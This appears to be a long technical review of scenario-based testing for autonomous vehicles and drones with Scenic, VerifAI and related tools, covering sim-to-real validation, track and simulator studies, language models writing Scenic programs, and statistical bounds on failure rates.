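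The distance between two trajectories combines seconds and metres, and a user can change how much each counts. In the GoMentum study, the simulated and real trajectories were between 5 and 11 apart. If one second counts the same as one metre, a distance of 5 means that the timeline has to shift by up to five seconds to bring the paths within 5 m of each other, which is a lot for a right turn at a junction.

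### Why the guarantees don't carry over

Deshmukh and colleagues proved that if two trajectories are close in this metric, they satisfy similar requirements. Only the numerical limits in the formula have to be relaxed. In principle, this lets a tester carry a result from a simulator to the real world.

The 2.5 m rule shows how much relaxing it would take. Suppose the metric compares the distance between car and pedestrian in the two runs, and the result is δ. If the simulated run satisfies

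G(dist > 2.5)

then the real run satisfies

G(dist > 2.5 − δ)

With δ = 5, this guarantees only that the car stays more than −2.5 m from the pedestrian, which is true of every run, even one with a collision. To guarantee 2.5 m on the track, the simulated car would have to stay more than 7.5 m away, or 13.5 m if δ is 11. Comparing the positions of the car and pedestrian, instead of the distance between them, can require an even larger allowance. Fremont and colleagues therefore chose not to transfer guarantees from the simulator to the track.

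Another obstacle is that they could measure δ only for completed runs, while a guarantee about the next run needs an upper limit on δ for every run the scenario allows. Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool that runs two systems repeatedly, searching for the input that makes their behavior differ most. That many runs are practical when both systems are computer models, but not when one is a physical car and dummy.

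Even two computer models can differ more than an engineer would expect. In one case study, the models differed only in the numerical method used to solve the equations, and this was enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

### Three stages of software

Apollo handles a pedestrian in three stages. Perception detects the person and tracks their position, prediction estimates where they will go next, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Fremont and colleagues found causes of the unsafe behaviour in all three.

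The clearest failure was in perception, where Apollo lost track of the pedestrian several times. This can cause errors in later stages even if they work as designed. Software that treats a reappearing pedestrian as a new one has less information for predicting their next step. A pedestrian who hesitates also makes prediction harder, because someone standing still in the road may be about to walk on, turn back or let the car pass.

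A run can fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons, and the 62.5% figure reflects only whether the outcomes matched. If the simulated car failed because its planner was too aggressive, and the real car failed because its sensors lost track of the pedestrian, the table would still record a match. Fixing the planner would then eliminate the simulated failure but not the real one.

In the taxiing study, the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values to find the faulty component. A similar test would work on a track, where the dummy's position is known. Giving Apollo that position in place of its own estimate would show whether prediction and planning could have kept the car clear of the dummy.

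Simulators still differ from real roads, as they did in 2020. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports that engineers still have trouble reproducing reflections, shadows and the behaviour of sensors. One participant pointed out that a network may also behave differently once engineers have converted it to run on the car's own computer, which has less power and different delays. Better graphics can't remove this difference, because a simulation that runs the original network is testing slightly different software from the car's.

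### The cost of a run, and the end of LG's simulator

The team ran 56 simulations for every run on the track. Each track run needs the site, the car, the dummy, the platform and people to reset everything and keep it safe. Several of the same researchers later described this way of checking failures as labour-intensive and said it doesn't scale.

The study would also be difficult to repeat now because LG stopped developing the simulator on 1 January 2022. The company told the Autoware Foundation (2022), which supports open-source driving software, that it had moved the engineers to work that mattered more to its business.

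The simulator's source code is public, but the last release depends on an LG web service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised to keep that service running only until the end of June 2022 and had no plans to publish its code or hand the project to anyone else. Volunteers began a local replacement called *SORA SVL*. According to Scenic's documentation, the interface to LG's simulator is deprecated in version 3, and anyone who still needs it should use version 2.

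A Scenic program describes the scene in general terms, so it can still be used after a simulator is replaced, but the measured results don't carry over to the new simulator. If someone moved the right-turn scenario to CARLA, the renderer, sensor models and physics would all be different, and the 23 track runs would not show how well that combination matches reality.

### Looking for the same situation in recordings

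Testers can also check a simulated failure against real recordings of the same situation, which costs less than a track test. Companies and universities have collected large sets of driving data, labelled with each object's position and type. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses a Scenic program as a search query on such data. If a detector fails on simulated images from a scenario, a tester can find real images that match the scenario and run the detector on those.

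An image matches if the Scenic program could have generated its labels, however small the probability. Extra objects in the image don't prevent a match. The search program first pairs each object in the Scenic program with a labelled object in the image. It then checks one feature at a time, starting with those that don't depend on others. For a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the ego car, it checks that the ego car is on a road, then that it faces the right way, and then that the other car is at a permitted distance. A solver handles each check as a formula, much as in Seshia's early work on processors.

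The team tried this on 700 images from nuScenes, a public dataset, using recordings from Boston with no more than four objects in each. Three people searched the same images by eye, and the team counted only the images on which all three agreed.

| Scenario | Images all three people chose | Images the program chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing the car or across its path | 42 | 58 |
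| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Ego car driving against the traffic, with another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane on the right | 0 | 0 |

The program found every image that the people had agreed on. Of its 16 extra images in the first row, eight were correct and eight were wrong because of labelling errors, such as a pedestrian who was really on the pavement. The comparison slightly understates how well the people did, since an image counts as missed even if two of them spotted it and one overlooked it.

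The program didn't save much time. It took between 7 and 40 minutes for each scenario, while a person took about an hour for all five. The advantage would be greater on a dataset too large for anyone to look through.

### From photographs to video

In November 2025, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the search to recordings over time, in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*. Recordings can show behaviour that a single image can't, such as a pedestrian hesitating. Their program turns each object's behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of what the object may do next. At every time step, it compares the actions the scenario permits with the labelled actions, such as "follow lane" or "change lane". The recording matches if the two agree for a chosen number of consecutive steps.

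In the paper's example, a car follows its lane and changes lanes to avoid a stationary car. The distance that triggers the change is random, between 1 and 15 m.

| Time step | Distance (m) | Actions the scenario permits | Action in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | follow lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 14 | follow or change lane | follow lane |
| 2 | 10 | follow or change lane | change lane |
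| 3 | 6.03 | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 4 | 1.41 | follow or change lane | follow lane |

The recording matches at all five steps. If the car had changed lane at 20 m, the recording would not have matched, because the scenario doesn't permit a change that early.

For the same reason, a recording can match the scenario even if the car never changes lanes. The scenario permits a car to follow its lane and never come within 15 m of the stationary one. A tester who wants to see a lane change has to write a query that requires it.

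Kim and colleagues tested the search on 20 short nuScenes videos, five for each of four scenarios, and compared it with two general-purpose AI models from 2024 that took the videos as input.

| Method | Correct answers out of 20 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic query | 16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 41.19 |
| Claude 3.5 | 9 | 6.33 |

The query is clearly faster once the labels exist, but its accuracy lead over GPT-4o, four videos out of 20, could easily be chance. The methods also had different tasks. The query used labels with exact positions, while the AI models had only the pictures and also had to identify which object was which to get credit.

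All the mistakes that Kim and colleagues describe came from the labels. The dataset included the positions, but another neural network had supplied the action labels. In one video, that network labeled a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when the car only turned left.

Crowded scenes are also a problem because the number of ways to match objects to parts grows very fast as objects are added. Eight objects can be paired with eight parts in 40,320 ways, and searches of that size exceeded the ten-second limit.

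### What a recording can't check

Both studies show that the search can find the right recordings. Neither went on to run a driving system on the matching data, so they don't show whether simulated failures repeat in those recordings.

For the GoMentum scenario, a tester could search for recordings of a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitates, then check whether Apollo's perception loses track of the pedestrian in those too. The recordings would need to come from sensors like those on the Lincoln, because otherwise the different sensors might cause a failure. The query can also use only what the labels include. The nuScenes labels give each object's position, heading and type but not its colour, so a tester couldn't use them to check VerifAI's crash with the orange car.

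Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, and the search of 700 images for a car cutting in found none. Kim and colleagues consider an empty result useful because engineers then know which data to collect. But without matching images, engineers can't check whether the simulated failure also occurs on real data.

Testing on a recording is also not closed-loop, because Apollo's actions don't affect the images it receives next. If Apollo brakes late, the recorded car still moves as its driver chose. So researchers can use recordings to confirm a mistake by the perception software, but not the collision that follows from it.

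Mixed-reality testing combines a physical vehicle with simulated surroundings, so the vehicle's actions still affect what it senses next. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared it with pure simulation, tests that connect a vehicle to a simulator, and fully real runs, over hundreds of tests in matching scenarios. Mixed reality came closest to reproducing the real failures. For the right turn at GoMentum, the real Lincoln could drive towards a simulated pedestrian instead of a dummy that has to be reset and might be hit.

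## Who else has used the tools, and for what

Members of the Berkeley group or their partners carried out most of the studies described so far. A company can support such work with money, or with engineers and a system to test. It would be stronger evidence of adoption if outside researchers chose the tools for their own work, or if a company used them to develop a product.

### Sponsors and partners

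VerifAI's publication list has two papers under "industrial case studies", the Boeing taxiing study and the track tests with AAA and LG, both from 2020. People from the companies co-authored both papers, and the companies supplied the network, the test site or the simulator. The list still marks both papers as "to appear", so it has probably not been updated since 2020 and is a poor guide to later use.

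*A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) mentions the group's entry in a testing contest. The paper was the first to use VerifAI on software that predicts where other vehicles will go.

In their 2026 paper on estimating failure rates, Pomalapally and colleagues thank Nissan for support through iCyPhy, an industry-sponsored research centre at Berkeley. They tested a driving policy that comes with the MetaDrive simulator, not a Nissan system. Toyota had partly funded the group's work on engine controllers before either tool existed. A company that funds research is presumably interested in it, but its engineers may never use the software.

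A company's product can also appear in a test without the company being involved. In *Scenic for ROS*, Torfah, Kim and colleagues (2024) presented Scenic to robotics developers at a conference in Denmark. In one example, Toyota's Human Support Robot had to fetch a bottle of water along simulated corridors with chairs in the way. It failed to avoid chairs when moving backwards and had trouble planning a path. The slides don't mention any role for Toyota in the test. The speakers also asked the audience where in robotics Scenic was useful, which suggests they were still looking for users.

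None of these sources describes a company using Scenic or VerifAI to develop a product. This is only weak evidence that no company does, because companies seldom publish their internal test methods and anyone can download both tools without telling Berkeley.

### Apollo in a testing contest

In 2021 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, held a contest for testing self-driving software. According to *ViSTA* (2021), a paper about another entry, the contest required teams to test Baidu's Apollo in LG's simulator. The Berkeley group therefore couldn't pick a system that suited its tools.

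Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, took ten traffic situations from a report by the US road safety regulator and wrote a Scenic program for each. They tested each program for 30 minutes with the Halton sampler, which spreads tests evenly, and for another 30 with the bandit sampler, which uses earlier results. Apollo had to meet four rules:

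- stay at least 5 m from every other vehicle, measured between centres
- always be at least two seconds from coming that close, if both vehicles keep their current speed and direction
- move at least 11 m from its starting point
- stay within 0.5 m of the middle of its lane, on average.

For example, a car doing 10 m/s that is 13 m behind one doing 5 m/s will be within 5 m of it in 1.6 seconds. The faster car already breaks the second rule, but not yet the first.

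The table shows how many runs broke the 5 m rule.

| Situation | Halton sampler | Bandit sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change or low-speed merge | 52 of 52 | 56 of 56 |
| Following another car | 9 of 56 | 11 of 53 |
| Parallel parking between cars | 51 of 51 | 52 of 52 |
| School bus on a two-way road | 55 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | 30 of 76 | 47 of 53 |
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 |
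| Going straight on as an oncoming car turns left | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 |
| Left turn as a car comes from the side | 0 of 57 | 0 of 56 |
| Right turn as a car comes from the side | 0 of 55 | 0 of 53 |
| Left turn as a pedestrian crosses | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 |

The high counts exaggerate the danger because they use the same 5 m rule that cars break when they pass safely in neighbouring lanes. A perfect parking manoeuvre also breaks it, since the driver normally pulls up beside the front car, with the two cars' centres about 3 m apart.

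The zeros are also hard to interpret, because some may reflect a stuck car rather than safe driving. Viswanadha and colleagues report that in several junction runs Apollo got stuck at a stop sign and never completed its turn. A car stuck there can't come close to anyone in the junction, and it meets the 11 m rule if it drove that far to reach the sign. A rule that the car must clear the junction within a minute would have distinguished the two cases.

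Watching the simulations revealed more definite faults. Apollo sometimes stopped far beyond the white line at a junction. It ignored pedestrians even though they appeared on its display, which suggests the fault was in prediction or planning rather than perception. It also ran into the car ahead in a few dozen runs, according to the paper. In the table, only 20 runs of that situation broke the 5 m rule, so some of these collisions probably happened in other runs.

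Another fault was in the test setup. Apollo sometimes never received a destination and hardly moved, so the team included the 11 m rule to catch such runs. The Halton sampler found 17 of them and the bandit sampler found 42. The bandit sampler may have found more because it favours tests that break as many rules as possible, and a failed connection counted as a broken rule.

Using earlier results made little difference to how often runs broke the 5 m rule. The rate was 43% for the Halton runs and 49% for the bandit runs. Viswanadha and colleagues say violations were spread fairly evenly in many of the situations, so the bandit sampler had little to learn. They also suspect it had too few tests, since only 51 to 76 fit into half an hour.

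The bandit sampler left larger gaps in the feature space than the Halton sampler. The team measured them with ε-coverage, the smallest radius at which balls around all the tested points fill the space. For the oncoming car, ε was 0.9 with the Halton sampler and 50 with the bandit sampler. The radius combines features in different units, so it is useful only for comparing samplers on the same program.

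### Scenic connected to Autoware

*VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026), a September paper from Saitama University in Japan, is a stronger sign of outside interest. It connects Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system, to test whether roadside sensors make a car safer. These sensors feed a Dynamic Map, a shared record of nearby vehicles and pedestrians through which a car can detect traffic hidden behind a building.

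Ito and Azumi say they chose Scenic because its built-in probability distributions and hard and soft constraints let a short program produce many different dangerous scenes, and because it can express requirements about the order of events. Since Scenic is based on Python, it also works with existing Python libraries, and they consider it easier to read and learn than the industry's standard languages.

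They had to do a fair amount of work to use Scenic. It reads road maps in one format and Autoware uses another, so they wrote a converter. The program that normally runs Autoware's test scenarios couldn't read Scenic, so they added an interpreter. At each time step the simulator waits for Scenic's instructions, which keeps the two synchronised. They probably wouldn't have done this work if a language that Autoware's tools already supported had suited them as well.

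In the first experiment, the Autoware car and another vehicle approached a junction with poor visibility. Ito and Azumi counted a run as an edge case if the two vehicles passed the same point less than two seconds apart, or if they were less than three seconds from colliding at any moment. When the other vehicle could start anywhere on its approach road and set off after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs were edge cases. When the program placed it near the junction and released it as the Autoware car approached, 20 of 25 were. The average computing time per edge case fell from 260 to 110 seconds.

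This doubling is probably not chance, but it came from specifying in the program where the danger was. The other vehicles were also faster in the constrained version, averaging 11.5 m/s instead of 7.5. Its edge cases were less varied, too. All 20 involved vehicles passing the same point in quick succession, while the 10 from the looser program also included runs in which a collision was less than three seconds away.

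In the second experiment, a driver ran a red light at a junction. Autoware crashed in 39 of 50 runs without the Dynamic Map and in 20 of 50 with it. The map received exact positions from the simulator with no delays or lost messages, so it would probably help less with real sensors. Some of the remaining crashes happened because Autoware slowed for a distant car that the map had reported, and a nearer car that didn't give way then hit it.

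### The industry's own languages

OpenSCENARIO is a family of standards from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, and it includes two very different languages. In OpenSCENARIO XML, a tester specifies each manoeuvre and what triggers it, and a simulator carries out the instructions. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, which is declarative, the tester states what should be true and a tool works out how to make it happen.

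Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, use overtaking as an example. The fragment below, adapted from theirs, puts one car 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane:

```
tail.drive() with:
    lane(same_as: lead, at: start)
    position([10..20]m, behind: lead, at: start)
```

On a straight road, this Scenic code does nearly the same:

```
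lead = new Car
tail = new Car behind lead by Range(10, 20)
```

In Scenic, the range makes every distance between 10 and 20 m equally likely, so testers can use the program to estimate how often a system fails. The OpenSCENARIO fragment only sets the permitted distances, and the tool that reads it picks one.

The languages differ more once the cars move. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the tester can make `tail` finish in front by adding a line that requires it to be 5 to 10 m ahead at the end. In Scenic, the tester writes a behaviour that changes lane and accelerates, and can then use a temporal requirement to discard the runs in which `tail` doesn't get past. Bartocci and colleagues classify Scenic as an operational language, which specifies how a scenario runs. That label fits movement, but it fits the starting scene less well, because a Scenic program can describe that scene by stating constraints.

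A declarative scenario needs a tool that can find movements to satisfy it. Foretellix supplies one such commercial tool, Foretify, which Bartocci and colleagues say supports OpenSCENARIO DSL. Foretellix had earlier published its own declarative language, M-SDL (Measurable Scenario Description Language), a forerunner of OpenSCENARIO DSL. M-SDL also lets testers list the quantities whose coverage a tool should measure, whereas the Berkeley team in the IEEE contest calculated coverage separately.

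Bartocci and colleagues published RoadLogic in March 2026. As far as they know, it is the first open-source program that turns such descriptions into simulations. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and a logic solver finds a sequence of moves that meets the description. A motion planner turns the moves into realistic driving, and a monitor checks the result. In 70 runs, ten for each of seven scenarios, every simulation matched its description, and most took minutes to produce.

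The ten simulations of a scenario were often nearly identical, because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. Bartocci and colleagues got more variety by drawing starting distances and other values at random, as a Scenic program already does, but some runs then timed out or failed to match the description. RoadLogic covers only part of the language and doesn't yet support events or roads other than highways.

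A run can meet every condition in a declarative description without showing the intended behaviour. RoadLogic produced one such run, in which the car in front also changed lane, so both cars ended up in the left lane in the right order without a normal overtaking manoeuvre. Bartocci and colleagues had to add a rule that the car in front stays in its lane.

### Language models that write Scenic

Several teams have tried using language models to write Scenic programs from plain descriptions, so that testers don't have to learn Scenic. *David vs. Goliath*, published in October 2025, compares 13 models, including nine open ones that a company can run on its own computers. The researchers, from Clemson University in South Carolina and OTH Regensburg in Germany, collected 146 Scenic programs with descriptions and set aside 30 for testing.

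They recorded how often Scenic could compile the generated program and how often it started a simulation in CARLA. They also calculated edit similarity, which is one minus the number of single-character changes needed to turn the generated program into the reference program, divided by the length of the longer one. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of edit similarity and the compilation rate. GPT-4o had 64.9% and 86.7%, so its score was

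2 × 64.9 × 86.7 / (64.9 + 86.7) = 74.2

The table shows some of the models, each with its best prompt. The sizes of the open models are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Compiled | Started in CARLA | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 70.0% | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 | 73.3% | 63.3% | 69.5 |
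| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 53.3% | 66.5 |
| CodeLlama, 34 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 40.0% | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.2 |

With 30 test cases, each program accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so many of these differences are too small to matter. Newer models have also overtaken these, and the ranking is unlikely to hold for their successors.

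The prompt mattered more than the choice among the better models. Given only the description, GPT-4o produced no programs that compiled. With three example programs, 11 of 30 compiled, and with three chosen for their similarity to the description, 20 did. Adding step-by-step instructions and Scenic documentation raised this to 26. Public Scenic code is scarce and much of it uses outdated syntax, so the model's training data probably contained little code that it could copy.

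Eleven researchers also rated the simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o scored 52.8 out of 100, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88% of that. The reference programs scored 93.8. The models earned about two thirds of the available points on easy descriptions but only a quarter on hard ones, which tend to involve several moving vehicles and custom behaviours.

The automatic measures can be misleading. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the highest compilation rate, but the researchers found that its scenes often left out key elements or added unwanted ones. Edit similarity can also miss serious mistakes. Changing `Range(5, 10)` to `Range(50, 100)` adds only two characters but puts the other car ten times further away. The correlation between edit similarity and the experts' ratings was only 0.26 for individual programs. It was 0.85 for the models' average scores, but with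 five models that could be chance.

For safety testing, a program that runs but describes the wrong scene is worse than one that fails to compile. If a tester asks for a pedestrian behind a parked van and the model leaves out the van, the car may pass a hundred easy tests. Somebody who can read Scenic still has to check the program, or at least look at a sample of its scenes.

### Why take the language without the search?

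Ito and Azumi used Scenic without VerifAI and left guided search for future work. *David vs. Goliath* treats falsification as complementary and doesn't use it. Bartocci and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Karimi and Duggirala, who generated junction tests with a logic solver and used Scenic to run them. Torfah and colleagues thank Duggirala for contributing to Scenic, so even someone close to the project used Scenic with a different way of choosing tests.

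This is a small sample, but I think the pattern makes sense. Every tester has to describe situations, and doing so by hand with exact coordinates is tedious. Scenic solves that problem as soon as they start using it. A guided search also needs a score that reflects danger, and the Apollo results show how easily a plausible score can go wrong. VerifAI also has more competitors, because many existing optimisers can do its part of the job.

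The systems in these studies also failed so often that random sampling was enough to find failures. Autoware crashed in 78% of the red-light runs without the map, and Boeing's original network failed in 45% of its tests. When random sampling finds a failure every few minutes, the tester's time is better spent working out what causes the failures than improving the search.

Outside users have kept some of the Berkeley group's approach. Ito and Azumi tested a complete driving system in a closed loop and judged it by measurable distances in time, much as the group recommends. They did not use temporal logic or search for low satisfaction values, the parts of the approach that look most like formal methods.

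The search should become more useful as systems improve and failures become rarer. Ito and Azumi's constrained runs took 88 seconds each, nearly all of it in the simulator and Autoware, since Scenic draws a scene in less than a tenth of a second. If a system failed once in 10,000 runs, random sampling at that speed would take about ten days to find each failure.

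## From finding failures to bounding their probability

The main objection to falsification is that a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Since November 2025 the Berkeley group has published two methods that address this. Both draw tests at random from Scenic programs instead of searching for low scores.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 scenes independently from a Scenic program and the system passes every test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that happening would be

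(1 − p)^1000

which is one in a thousand when p is about 0.69%. The tester can therefore claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.69%. "Confidence" here describes the method: someone who used it many times would state a correct limit at least 99.9% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failure rate is below (99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
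| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.069% |

The limit doesn't collapse if a test fails. One failure in 1,000 runs raises it from 0.69% to about 0.92%.

The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, the bound from the first section, is still valid but loose. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 5.9% on the failure probability. A common shortcut, which takes the observed failure rate plus or minus a few standard errors, can give a range that is too narrow. With no failures, the range has zero width, so the system appears perfect. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools for statistical model checking use unsound methods, whose results are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

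The limit also holds only for the distribution in the Scenic program. If the program makes 1% of scenes rainy, 1,000 runs include about ten in the rain. At the same confidence, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 50% in the rain.

### Why active sampling breaks the calculation

An active sampler's tests are neither independent nor drawn from the program's distribution, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

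In the taxiing study, after about 1,200 runs, the cross-entropy sampler was starting only 1% of its tests on a 1,400 m stretch of the 2,000 m runway. Suppose it had kept to those probabilities and the next 1,000 tests had all passed. Only about ten would have started on that stretch, so the failure rate there could have been almost 50%. Since 70% of ordinary runs start there, the overall failure rate could have been nearly 35% rather than 0.69%.

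In principle, a tester can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the test's probability under the original program divided by its probability under the sampler. A test that started between 1,400 and 1,600 m would get a weight of 10/79, or about 0.13. One from the neglected stretch would get a weight of 70/1, so a single failure there would add seven percentage points to an estimate based on 1,000 tests. The corrected estimate is right on average but varies widely where the sampler has run few tests. The correction is also harder to apply to a sampler that changes its probabilities after every run.

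Viswanadha and colleagues recognised the problem in 2021 and calculated confidence intervals only for the Halton sampler, which they treated as an approximation of random sampling. Running five simulations in parallel cut the width of those intervals to between 44% and 61% of the serial version's. But Halton points aren't independent either, because the sequence is designed to avoid clumps. The estimates may well be better than those from random sampling, but the intervals aren't guaranteed to have the stated 95% coverage.

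### A failure rate for driving as a whole

Carmakers prefer testing selected dangerous scenarios to driving billions of test miles, but passing many such tests doesn't give them a failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists four questions that testers can't answer with current practice: when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than random driving, and how the simulator's accuracy affects the result.

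They propose measuring the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, where the scenarios occur as often as they do in real operation. If driving consists of several types of situation, this is

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

where θ₁ is the failure rate in the first type and w₁ is the share of driving that it makes up. Most Scenic case studies estimate a single θᵢ. In the CARLA study, for example, the driving program came too close to a car running a red light in 21% of runs. If that situation arises once in 10,000 junction crossings, it adds only about 0.002 percentage points to the failure rate per crossing. A total needs every type of situation and its weight, and the weights have to come from traffic data.

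Zhao and colleagues also question whether targeted testing removes more risk. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds dozens of such faults may barely improve safety.

Their model makes the comparison precise. Suppose a system has one fault, which causes failure with probability q in a random scenario, and engineers fix it completely if any test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure rate is

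q(1 − q)^t

If the tester instead divides the tests equally among n types of scenario, and the fault occurs in only one type, the expected rate is

q(1 − d)^(t/n)

where d is the failure rate within that type. The next table uses invented numbers: q is one in 1,000, and there are 1,000 tests and 20 types of scenario.

| Where the fault occurs | Chance that random tests miss it | Chance that 50 tests of each type miss it |
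|---|---|---|
| A type that makes up 1% of driving (d = 10%) | 37% | 0.5% |
| A type that makes up 50% of driving (d = 0.2%) | 37% | 90% |

Targeted testing is far better at finding a fault in the rare situation and far worse at finding one in the common situation. VerifAI's active samplers are more sophisticated than dividing tests equally between the two situations, but they carry the same risk. They save tests if the failures are where the scores indicate.

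Zhao and colleagues conclude that testing alone isn't enough for very low failure rates. A tester also needs another kind of evidence and a sound way to combine it with the test results.

### ScenicProver

Vin and colleagues published ScenicProver in November 2025 and later revised it. The user divides the system into components, such as sensors, a controller and brakes, and specifies each one's inputs and outputs. A component can be a few lines of readable code or a black box. Each has a contract consisting of an assumption and a guarantee, and a run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does.

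One contract in the braking example covers a filter that can override the car's throttle. The contract has no assumptions and guarantees that the filter always commands full braking when the measured distance to the car ahead falls below a set limit.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- **Tests.** It draws a fixed number of independent runs from a Scenic program, counts those that satisfy the contract, and calculates a lower limit on the success rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, the exact calculation behind the first table. Fixing the number in advance matters, because a tester who stops as soon as the results look good has more chances to be lucky than the formula allows for.
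- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every step of a mathematical argument. A valid proof counts as 100%, whatever the Scenic program's distribution.
- **Assumptions.** The user states that a contract holds, with a given probability and confidence, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it.

It then combines the contracts into one for the whole system. If perception fails in at most 5% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%, at least one of them fails in at most 6%, so both work in at least 94%. This rule holds even if the two tend to fail together, whereas the error tables for TaxiNet needed successive mistakes to be independent. If the tester obtained the results independently, their confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8%.

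The rule gives a weaker limit for a system with many parts. Ten components with a limit of 99% each give a system limit of only 90%.

The last step is to produce a report, called an assurance case, that traces the system's guarantee back to the individual proofs, tests and assumptions, so that a reviewer can see which claims nobody has tested.

### Braking with three sensors

In Vin and colleagues' main example, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The simulated radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. The camera's readings contain a little random noise.

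The manufacturers are assumed to guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in good weather. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median must be too. A Lean proof establishes this for all possible readings. For example, if the true distance is 20 m and the readings are 20.05, 19.93 and 27 m, the median is 20.05 m.

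These conditions make up about 35% of the scenario, and ScenicProver can check from the starting scene whether they apply. If they do, it counts the run as a success without simulating it. It uses the whole testing budget on the other 65%, where the car ahead is narrow or the weather is bad.

For comparison, Vin and colleagues ran an analysis that tested every condition and didn't use the manufacturers' guarantees. They gave each analysis eight hours. The table leaves out runs that Scenic rejected.

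| | Tests in all conditions | Tests only where the guarantees don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as successes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with a perception failure | 220 | 197 |
| Lower limit for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower limit for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last two rows differ by exactly one percentage point because both analyses assume that the brakes work in at least 99% of runs. So the whole-car limit could never exceed 99%, no matter how many perception tests the car passed.

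Vin and colleagues describe the first analysis as testing the system as a monolith, but according to its assurance case, that analysis tested only perception and combined the result with the same proofs and assumptions about the rest of the car. A test of the whole car would count a run as a failure only if the distance fell to 5 m or less. It might give a much higher limit than 91.55%, because a distance reading that is 0.2 m wrong for a moment counts as a perception failure but rarely brings the car too close.

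The improvement of three points is also hard to explain. Both analyses used the same Scenic program. In the second, perception failed in 5.4% of the difficult runs. If it never fails in the easy conditions, the first analysis should have found about 128 failures, but it found 220, which is far too many to be chance. The extra failures may have occurred because the simulated sensors sometimes break their guarantees, but perception would then have to fail more often in the easy conditions (about 7.5%) than in the difficult ones. Some other difference between the analyses therefore seems more likely.

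With 128 failures, the first analysis would have given a limit of about 94.4% for the whole car. Skipping the easy conditions would then have gained only about 0.2 points. The principle is sound, but this example doesn't show that it gains three points.

### A drone near a wall

The second example is a cleaner comparison. An inspection drone must stay more than 1 m from a wall and from the floor. It estimates its position in two ways, by satellite and from its camera and motion sensors, and uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle. A speed limiter allows it to approach the wall at no more than

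measured distance − 3.2

in metres per second, up to a maximum of 2. At a measured distance of 4.2 m it may approach at 1 m/s, and at 3.2 m it must stop approaching. The contract also requires the drone to make progress when it has enough room, so it can't pass by hovering in one place.

The proofs assume that both position estimates are guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.3 m if satellite reception is good and the wind is no stronger than the equipment's rating. Under that assumption, they cover every run that starts in those conditions.

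In eight hours of testing the whole drone, all 1,752 simulated runs passed, which gives a lower limit of 99.61% on the success rate. Vin and colleagues then spent another eight hours simulating only conditions the proofs didn't cover. All 1,738 of those runs passed, and the team counted another 1,980 as successes because the proofs covered them. The total of 3,718 successes raises the lower limit to 99.81%, so the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 0.39% to 0.19% with about the same number of simulations.

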